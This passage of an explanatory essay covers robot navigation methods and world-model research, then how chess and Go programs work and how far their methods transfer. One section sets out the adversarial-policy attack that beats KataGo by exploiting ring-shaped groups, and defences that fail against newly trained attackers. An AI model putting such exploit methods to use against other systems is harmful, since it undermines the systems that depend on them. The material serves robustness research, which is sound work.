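The program divides this 0.6-metre discrepancy among the three measurements in proportion to their variances, which are the squares of their typical errors. The variance is 0.25 for the wheels and 0.0625 for each of the two sensor readings. The program therefore attributes two thirds of the discrepancy (0.25/0.375) to the wheels and moves the robot's estimated position back by 0.4 metres, to 5.6. It attributes one sixth to the original sensor reading and moves the door on the map from 10 metres to 10.1. It attributes the remaining 0.1 metres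 to the new reading. A real robot does this with thousands of measurements, and when it recognises a place it has already passed, it can correct its estimate of its whole path since then.

The robot records where it can drive by dividing the floor into small squares and giving each a probability of being occupied. Suppose a square starts at 50%, and the sensor is three times as likely to report "occupied" when something is there as when the square is empty. One "occupied" reading raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a second raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. An equally strong reading of "free" lowers them back to 3 to 1, so the map can change when somebody moves a chair.

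The robot then looks for the lowest-cost path. The standard method, A*, gives each square a score f = g + h, where g is the cost of getting there from the start and h is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A* continues from the square with the lowest score. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the path A* finds has the lowest possible cost.

In the grid below, the robot starts at A2 and has to reach E2. It moves one square at a time. g is the number of moves from A2, and h is the number of rows and columns left to cross, ignoring walls. The squares show g + h, and A* never scores the blank ones.

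| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 5 + 1 |
| **2** | Start: 0 + 4 | Wall | Wall | Wall | Goal: 6 + 0 |
| **3** | 1 + 5 | Wall | Wall | Wall | |
| **4** | 2 + 6 | | | | |

The score stays at 6 along the top corridor all the way to the goal. A4 scores 8, so A* never explores the bottom corridor.

Now suppose the robot gets to B1 and finds a cabinet in C1. It marks C1 as occupied and searches again from B1. The only way left is back through the start and along the bottom, which takes 10 more moves. The whole trip takes 12 moves, instead of the 8 it would have taken if the robot had known about the cabinet from the beginning. So the robot can get around an obstacle nobody told it about, even though it doesn't know what a cabinet is.

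### One robot with a model and one without

A* came out of the project that built Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey moved among a few rooms containing large, plain blocks, and it kept a model of them as a list of logical statements, such as which room each block was in. Its planner, STRIPS, had a description of each action's conditions and effects. To push a block through a doorway, for example, Shakey had to be next to the block, and afterwards the block would be in a different room. The planner looked for a chain of actions that would change the current list into one in which the goal was true. Shakey could work out a new plan for a new goal, but only in a world that its builders had simplified and described for it.

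Brooks thought that most activity needs no such model, and he built his robots in layers that all ran at once. The bottom layer moved the robot away from anything too close. A layer above it made the robot wander, and a higher one could steer it towards a distant spot while the bottom layer kept preventing collisions. One of his group's robots, Herbert, went into offices at MIT and collected empty drink cans without a map of the building. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of relying on a description that may be out of date.

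Herbert didn't need a map because it didn't have to reach any particular place. Maja Matarić, in the same group, built Toto, a robot that could return to a chosen place. One of Toto's layers recorded walls and corridors as a network of linked landmarks, which is a simple map even though no central program consulted it. Many later robots combine the two designs by running fast reflexes beneath a planner that uses a map.

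### What a grid of occupied squares leaves out

An occupancy grid records that something is in the way but not what it is. A closed door, a curtain and a brick wall can all look the same on it, though a person would open the door and push the curtain aside. A car's grid may mark a plastic bag and a block of concrete the same way.

People are harder still. The square a pedestrian occupies will probably be free in a second, but where they step next depends on where they are going and whether they have seen the robot. They may go first if the robot waits, or stop if it creeps forward. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles that don't react to the robot can get stuck at a busy doorway because every path looks blocked.

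A sign with an arrow and the words "use other entrance" can save a robot a long search, but only if the robot can read it and work out which entrance it means. Rules also have exceptions. A driver may need to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down van, which requires some understanding of what the line is for.

Premise 1 refers to these abilities, and neither the ant nor A* has them. But engineers can add separate programs to recognise doors, predict where pedestrians will walk and read signs. The argument that navigation requires the whole cluster of abilities therefore depends on situations where such separate programs are not enough, perhaps because nobody foresaw the combination of circumstances.

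### Does wider competence need a model?

A mathematical result from Google DeepMind contradicts the strong form of Brooks's view. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which predicts the result of each action.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with some probability P, unknown to us, each time a robot pushes it. Before making 10 pushes, the robot must commit to one of two goals, either at most k openings or more than k. We repeat this for different values of k. If P is 0.8, the chance of more than 7 openings is about 68%, and the chance of at most 8 is about 62%. A competent robot will therefore choose "more than" when k is 7 and "at most" when k is 8. Anyone who sees the choice change there can infer that the door opens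 about 8 times in 10. The robot's choices contain this information whether or not its designers gave it a model.

The theorem makes this exact. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, and let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An observer can then recover every transition probability P with an error of at most

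√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 when n is 11 and 0.06 when n is 101. Agents that can manage longer sequences must therefore have more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action does not need a model.

They also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a good model as long as average performance was high.

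The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state, that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. These assumptions limit how far it applies to a real street. Two follow-up papers relax some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and requires competence at fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance and shows that agents with a partial view must also have memory that distinguishes situations with different futures.

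Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test, so the ant is not a counterexample. It has to get back to the nest and to a few feeding places, and it has what those tasks require. It evolved with little need to cope with being carried home by an experimenter.

So the theorem supports part of premise 1, that an agent with many goals must have learned how its surroundings work. But a model of 20 states is a world model in this sense, and nobody would call it general intelligence. Going to a new place also requires more knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same ones, because the agent must know what causes what. They conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate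 model of the world. This difficulty could mean that AI lacks an important idea, or just that it needs far more data.

### Maps that nobody programmed

Researchers had already looked for such models inside trained agents. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a point at a given distance and direction inside copies of real houses. The robots had no built-in bias towards maps and could sense only their own movement, like an ant in a metal channel.

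These blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. They followed walls, and they detected a collision when they tried to move and their position didn't change. They almost never succeeded without memory, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

The researchers tested what the memory held by giving it to a second blind agent at the same starting point. On a measure that combines success with the directness of the path, the original agents scored 62.9%. The second agents scored 85.0%, cutting out detours the original agents had taken. Another program could partly reconstruct floor plans from the same memories, including some areas the original agent had never entered.

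This is strong evidence that a map can arise just from learning to get around. But the researchers found no conclusive sign of such maps in agents that could see, perhaps because sight made easier solutions available. Variety in training also mattered, since an agent that trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

A study of taxi routes seemed to show the opposite, that a system could navigate well without a proper map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Each model received the start, the destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers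 then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones to simulate detours. The table shows the share of trips with no illegal move, by how often they replaced a turn.

| Routes used in training | Never | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, with varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

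The researchers drew the street map implied by the wandering model's directions and found streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that even this model was far from having the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the same wandering model did have the map. They could reliably read the taxi's position from the model's internal activity for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to put the taxi somewhere else, the model usually chose the right move for the new position. The model also had something like a compass pointing to the destination.

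The errors occurred because the model lost track of its position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network, so their signals overlap. Late in a long trip, when the goal was still far away, the signal for the true position weakened, and the model could choose a turn that was legal at a different intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. In the model trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections, so the earlier conclusion holds for that model but not for the wandering one.

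The wandering model's fault resembles that of the robot in Moravec's corridor, which miscounted the doors and then did everything else correctly. Both machines had lost track of where they were, though an observer who saw only their behaviour might have blamed a lack of understanding.

### The brain's maps and abstract thought

Brain research offers some support for the idea that thinking depends on navigation. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced points across a room. Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, had people learn about pictures of birds whose necks and legs varied in length. These two lengths define an abstract space, like the two directions on a map. As people imagined the birds changing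 shape, brain scans picked up a six-fold pattern like the one grid cells produce during navigation. Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal–entorhinal circuit*, trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick. Some cells fired at particular pitches, including some that act as place cells when the rat moves around.

So mammals seem to use some of the same machinery for places and for other things that vary continuously. This doesn't show that abstract thought has to begin with movement, because the machinery might be a general way of storing relations, with space as its most familiar use. We also can't infer what a machine needs from a shared code in mammals. The taxi model learned the layout of Manhattan from lists of turns, without ever seeing a street or moving along one.

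### What each kind of navigation needs

The four kinds of navigation make very different demands.

| Kind of navigation | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Following a known route | Sensing the route and stopping for obstacles | A map, planning |
| Reaching a point on a map | Tracking position, searching for a path, replanning | Knowing what objects are for |
| Finding something in an unmapped place | Memory of where one has been; to be quick, expectations about how such places are laid out | Sight, if the direction and distance of the goal are known |
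| Moving among people and unexpected events | All of the above, plus predicting people, recognising what things are, reading signs and judging exceptions to rules | Not yet clear |

Premise 1 is false for following known routes and reaching points on a map, where a few well-understood methods are enough. It is too strong for unmapped places, since blind agents with only memory and a sense of their own movement can cross unfamiliar houses. Finding a cup in such a house is harder, because it helps to know that cups are usually in kitchens. The premise is most plausible for busy streets and homes. Even there, separate programs might together handle enough situations to work without anything we would call general intelligence, and driverless cars are the largest test of this so far.

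## How did computers master chess and Go?

Some founders of AI expected a strong chess program to reveal a great deal about thinking. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, but it took forty.

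In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that winning at chess would take general intelligence. He imagined that a program able to beat anyone might turn down a game by saying "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979.

Both expectations assumed that a champion program would need abilities that people also use outside chess. Deep Blue won without them.

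### Deep Blue

Deep Blue chose its moves by tree search. A tree search program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on until it runs out of time. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and works backwards, assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program.

Alpha-beta pruning saves work by skipping replies that cannot change the decision. Newell and Simon were among several people who invented it independently. Suppose the program has three possible moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and higher scores are better for the program. The program checks the replies from left to right.

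| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **B** | 1 | Skipped | Skipped | At most 1 |
| **C** | 6 | 2 | Skipped | At most 2 |

Move A is worth 3 because the opponent would choose the first reply. The first reply to B leaves the program with only 1. The opponent might have an even stronger reply, but B is already worse than A, so the program can drop B without checking the other replies. C still looks good after the first reply, but the second rules it out. The program plays A after scoring six positions instead of nine, and scoring the other three would not have changed its choice.

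The savings grow quickly with depth. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, produces 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. If the program always checked the best move first, alpha-beta would need to score only about 86,000 of them. Good ordering matters so much that chess programs run a shallow search first and use its results to order the moves for a deeper one.

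Since the search nearly always stops before the game is over, the program also needs to score unfinished positions. Deep Blue added up the values of about 8,000 features, such as extra pieces, open lines for rooks and the safety of the king. With made-up values, being a pawn ahead might add 1, a well-placed rook might add 0.2 and an exposed king might subtract 0.5, for a total of 0.7. This sum is misleading midway through an exchange of pieces, so chess programs usually follow the captures to their end before scoring the position.

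People supplied this chess knowledge. Deep Blue's designers aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books and add terms for every known weakness of computer players, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processors. Grandmasters also hand-picked the roughly 4,000 positions in its opening book, which let it play its first moves without a search. A database of 700,000 grandmaster games influenced its choices beyond the book, and stored tables gave the correct result for endings with very few pieces.

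The rest of Deep Blue's strength came from speed. It ran on an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, 16 on each of 30 nodes. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The designers measured an average of 126 million per second for the whole machine in the 1997 match, although the conference slides give 200 million. Even the higher figure is far below the chips' combined capacity of about a billion, because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors. One chip can waste time on a line that another chip's result would have ruled out. At 126 million positions per second, three minutes of search still covers more than 22 billion positions.

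Garry Kasparov won the first match, in February 1996, by 4 points to 2. For the rematch, the designers more than doubled the number of chips, but they thought the search was already good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. Deep Blue won in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Six games are too few to prove which player was stronger, but they were enough to refute Hofstadter's guess, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter later said, as quoted in Longreads, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He thought the victory explained nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard.

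### Why the same method failed at Go

John McCarthy observed that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Its move tree is much larger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

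Scoring unfinished positions was an even bigger obstacle. A chess program can estimate roughly who is ahead by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike. A large group may be secure or already doomed, depending on fights that will not finish for dozens of moves, and nobody had written a reliable formula for scoring such positions.

The best Go programs before AlphaGo mostly avoided the formula. They estimated a position's value by playing out many quick, partly random games from it, called rollouts, and counting the wins. This brought them to the level of strong amateurs.

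### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo used neural networks to make the search tree narrower and shallower. Its policy network gave every legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few moves. Its value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search did not have to go as deep.

The DeepMind team first trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from human games on an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human's move, and it was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. The team then trained a copy through self-play, having it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

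The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results. Successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same winner, so the network could predict the winner by recognising the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking just one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

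In the finished program, the original policy network worked better than the copy that had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more to explore, while self-play had trained the copy to favor a single best move. The copy was still useful because training on its games produced the better value network.

### How AlphaGo searched

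AlphaGo combined the networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one line at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet expanded. AlphaGo evaluates this position and uses the result to update its estimate of every move along the line. The next simulation uses the updated estimates to choose its moves.

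At each step, the search picks the move with the highest value of Q + u, where

u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and the total is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c, which was 5 in AlphaGo, controls how much the search explores. The bonus u is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a higher probability, but it shrinks as the search tries them.

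Suppose there are three moves and 100 simulations have already gone through this position.

| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.60 | 60 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| **B** | 0.36 | 36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| **C** | 0.04 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The search tries B and reaches a new position. The value network scores it −0.2, and a quick rollout from there ends in a loss, scored as −1. AlphaGo averages the two scores to get −0.6. This lowers B's average from 0.25 to 0.23, and its bonus also falls because it now has 37 visits. B's total drops to 0.70, so the next simulation tries A.

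After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often rather than the one with the highest average score, because a move tried only a few times can have a high average by luck.

Both networks and the search contributed a lot to AlphaGo's strength. Silver and colleagues compared versions of the program using Elo ratings, where a 230-point lead means about a 79% chance of winning. The policy network without any search rated 1,517. Adding search with the value network raised the rating to 2,177, while adding search with rollouts instead raised it to 2,416. The full single-machine program rated 2,890. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against its first professional opponent than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

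That opponent was the European champion, Fan Hui, who lost all five formal games in October 2015 but won two of five faster, informal ones. A stronger version of AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Many experts had expected a victory like this to take another decade. Lee won the fourth game after an outstanding 78th move, which AlphaGo answered with a mistake (Hassabis 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). The fifth game was close until the end of its 280 moves, and Fortune (2016) reported that AlphaGo had made a major error early in it.

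### What AlphaGo's successors removed

AlphaGo still depended on human games and on information about Go that its designers had chosen. Over the next three years, DeepMind removed most of this help.

| Program | Human games | Help specific to the game | Rules supplied to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Hand-chosen board features, Go's symmetries | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Go's symmetries | Yes |
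| AlphaZero | No | Little beyond the rules | Yes |
| MuZero | No | Little beyond the format of the board and moves | Only the legal moves in the current position |

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo's networks had received facts such as how many stones a move would capture and whether it would win a ladder, a common type of chase. AlphaGo Zero received only the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. It started by playing random moves, used one network for both the move probabilities and the value, and did no rollouts.

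It could improve without a teacher because searching produces better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but after looking ahead the search spends half its visits on it. Training then pushes the 0.2 towards 0.5. It also pushes the network's prediction of the winner towards the actual result. With p for the network's move probabilities, π for the search's, v for the predicted result and z for the real one, training reduces

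(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the network's internal weights from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but played much worse. Without human lessons, AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It learned ladders, one of the first things human beginners are taught, only late in training.

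In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rules of Go, and the earlier programs had used this symmetry to get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so the researchers stopped using it. They also stopped tuning the search separately for each game, except to adjust the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

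In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading program similar in design to Deep Blue, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory for the number of processor threads it was using, so the margin may overstate AlphaZero's advantage. DeepMind used the same general method for every game but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the chess network cannot play Go well.

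AlphaZero's search still used the rules to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to and when the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all three uses with a learned world model. One part of MuZero's network turns observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any points gained. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result from a hidden state. To consider a move and a reply, MuZero applies the second part twice instead of using the rules to work out each new position.

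The researchers trained the model on sequences from games MuZero had played, adjusting it until its predictions over the next five moves matched what the search had recommended and how the game had gone. The model's hidden states only had to keep the information that helps to choose moves, and did not have to resemble a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned to play 57 Atari video games from the screen, and outscored the best previous system in 42 of them. But this still fell short of learning in an open world. A program with the exact rules still ran every practice game and supplied the legal moves and the result. MuZero's model also predicted only one outcome for each action, and the method did not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

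### What the programs needed, and whether a street provides it

All these programs could try out moves in a simulator before playing them. Deep Blue, AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had exact simulators. MuZero learned its own, which worked well at Go even in searches about 100 times longer than those it had trained with. In the Atari games, though, going beyond about 100 simulations helped little, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned simulator was less accurate there. Simulators of a street are only approximate, so looking further ahead helps only as long as their predictions are good enough.

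Practice was also safe and inexpensive. People supplied most of Deep Blue's knowledge, but the later programs learned from millions of games, and losing one used only electricity and computer time. MuZero's main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to reuse old experience used 200 million, or about 39 days, and still did very well. A single car would need more than 800 years to make 44 million ten-minute trips on real streets, one for each of AlphaZero's chess practice games. A fleet can divide up the driving, but some mistakes will injure people. Simulated trips are cheap and safe, but their usefulness depends on how accurate the simulator is.

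The programs' input contained everything they needed. A photograph of a chessboard doesn't show whether a player may still castle, so AlphaZero's input included this, along with the last eight positions. MuZero received the last 32 frames of an Atari game because one frame doesn't show which way things are moving. On a street, a longer record only partly makes up for what the sensors miss, because earlier frames won't show a child who has been behind a parked van the whole time.

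Every game of chess or Go ends with a clear result, and that result was AlphaZero's only measure of success. In driving, only some things can be judged as clearly, such as whether a taxi arrived and whether it hit anything. Serious collisions are also rare, so a system trained only on them would learn almost nothing from most trips.

Finally, the programs had time to compute each move. Lee and AlphaGo each had two hours per game before overtime, and AlphaZero had a minute per move against Stockfish. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute, so it can't take that long to decide, although it can sometimes slow down or stop to gain time. Of the conditions missing on the street, this is probably the easiest to make up for. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 chess simulations in 40 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about half a metre. Much of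 the computation can also be done in advance, during training. The network from the largest version of AlphaGo Zero, choosing moves without search, rated 3,055, almost as high as the complete AlphaGo system that had beaten Fan Hui.

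## How far did mastery of games carry over to other tasks?

Premise 4 is that success in closed domains such as chess does not supply the abilities an open world requires. Testing it means looking for transfer, where a person or machine uses what they learned on one task to do better on another. Three things could have transferred from chess and Go: the trained programs, the method of training them, and the lessons researchers drew from the work. The programs hardly transferred, the method transferred surprisingly far, and people still argue about the lessons.

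### The trained programs

Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaZero's chess network could not have produced a move in Go. It had 4,672 outputs, one for each way of moving from each square, while the Go network had 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The researchers designed these formats by hand. *Learning to Play* notes that programs from an older line of research called general game playing work out their own formats from a written description of the rules, which makes them more general than AlphaZero in this respect.

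An agent can be highly skilled at a game without that skill extending to every version of the game or every situation in it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), cites experiments in which agents trained on an Atari game could fail in another of the game's built-in modes. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for weaknesses in a leading agent for simulated football. His program moved the ball around the pitch and kept the situations where the agent did much worse than other agents would have, some of which involved the offside rule.

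The best-known case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, regardless of how well it played Go otherwise. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its most effective strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surround KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups and keeps predicting a win until it is too late to save them.

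Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He said a human opponent would have spotted the danger easily. Wang and colleagues also found that their attack worked unchanged on other superhuman Go programs, and that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They trained the Go program on hand-made examples of the trick, ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced the network with one of a different type. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

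KataGo is strong against ordinary opponents, but self-play rarely produces these rings because neither copy of the program has a reason to build one, so the network gets little training in judging them. Driving also involves situations that are missing from the training data, but usually nobody is searching for them on purpose, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to how often a driving program would fail in normal traffic. The more worrying result for driving is that retraining on examples of a mistake fixed those examples but not very similar ones.

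### Search and self-play outside board games

Combining a neural network, search and extensive practice has worked in several fields unrelated to board games. In each case, someone first had to find a substitute for the rules of the game.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, adapted AlphaZero to look for faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers. The usual method for two 4 × 4 grids takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. The researchers turned the search for a better method into a game for one player:

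1. The "board" is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the multiplication problem.
2. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the array, and each pattern corresponds to one multiplication.
3. The game ends when every number in the array is zero, and each move costs a point.

A shorter game therefore gives a faster algorithm. The program, AlphaTensor, found one with 47 multiplications for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Its simulator was exact because subtraction always gives the same result, and any solution that reaches zero is guaranteed to be correct.

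Formal proof also has an exact equivalent of a game's rules. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a language called Lean. Lean checks each step and either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved. This gave AlphaProof the equivalent of legal moves, new positions and a clear win, and it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Later systems have gone much further in mathematics.

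*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), DeepMind's own history of its games research, traces AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, back to the game programs. But AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, without playing against itself or searching a tree of moves. The team's experience with large neural networks carried over more than the method that won at Go did.

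AI can struggle even at games with exact rules. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes research by Bei Zhou and Søren Riis on why learning patterns is not enough for some games. Their main example is Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from rows and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the rows hold 1, 3 and 5 objects. Removing three from the last row leaves 1, 3 and 2, which is a win for the player who just moved. Removing two instead leaves 1, 3 and 3, which is a loss. A short calculation on the row sizes, written in binary, always identifies the right move. But positions that look almost the same can have opposite results, so a network trained in AlphaZero's way struggles as the number of rows grows, and can lose to a child who knows the formula.

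So the method transfers to problems that have an easy way to try moves and a pattern that a network can learn. Driving has plenty of patterns, but practice is harder to arrange.

### Practice for cars and drones

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program without recordings of human drivers. They built a fast simulator in which copies of the program controlled all the traffic. The program earned rewards for reaching destinations and lost them for collisions and other faults. The researchers varied the rewards so that some copies drove more cautiously than others.

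One computer with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving per hour. In total, the program drove 1.6 billion kilometres, about as far as 80,000 people would drive in a year at 20,000 kilometres each. It then achieved the best results to date on three established driving tests, some of which use recorded traffic with human drivers. In the simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

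This result weakens premise 4. Self-play needs an opponent or partner, and practice with copies of itself prepared the program well for recorded human drivers. The worry had been that the copies would develop habits that worked among themselves but not in human traffic.

In this work, the rules consisted of road maps, a model of how vehicles move and the assumption that other road users behave like some version of the program. The program received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, so it did not have to find or identify anything in a camera image. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about negotiating with traffic but weak evidence about recognising what is on the road.

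Drone racing provides a test with real sensors. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that flew with one camera, a motion sensor and an onboard computer. It raced three human champions through a course of seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. Swift learned by trial and error in simulation, but it practised alone, without self-play or tree search.

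Swift's substitute for the rules of a game was a physics simulator that the researchers corrected with data from a real drone. They flew the drone around the course, measured where its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's, and added models of those differences to the training, using less than a minute of flight data. This shrank the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance between simulation and reality, enough for Swift to win.

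The gap between simulation and reality became small for the course Swift raced on. The human pilots could carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift had not trained to recover from one. It also needed the surroundings to look much as they had during data collection, so a change in lighting could make it fail, while the pilots adapted to such changes without preparation. Swift moved through the physical world faster than people could, but its task was close to a closed domain, with a known course, a known goal and only one other drone in the air.

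### Training one agent on many games

Training on many games might produce a broader program than training on one. Luo and colleagues distinguish between reusing a learning program's settings and reusing a trained network. DreamerV3, a learning program from DeepMind, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, but researchers trained it from scratch on each. In other systems, a single trained network plays many games. To find out whether that network's skill transfers, researchers have to test it on a game it wasn't trained on.

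DeepMind runs such tests in its SIMA project, whose agents see the screen, follow instructions in ordinary language and use a keyboard and mouse. In 2024, DeepMind reported that an agent trained on all but one of the project's games did nearly as well on the remaining game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. SIMA 2, which came out in 2025, uses the company's Gemini model for reasoning. On complex tasks, it succeeded about twice as often as the first version, which had a success rate of 31%, while people managed 71%. It also did better than the first version in two games that neither had trained on, a Viking survival game called ASKA and a research version of Minecraft.

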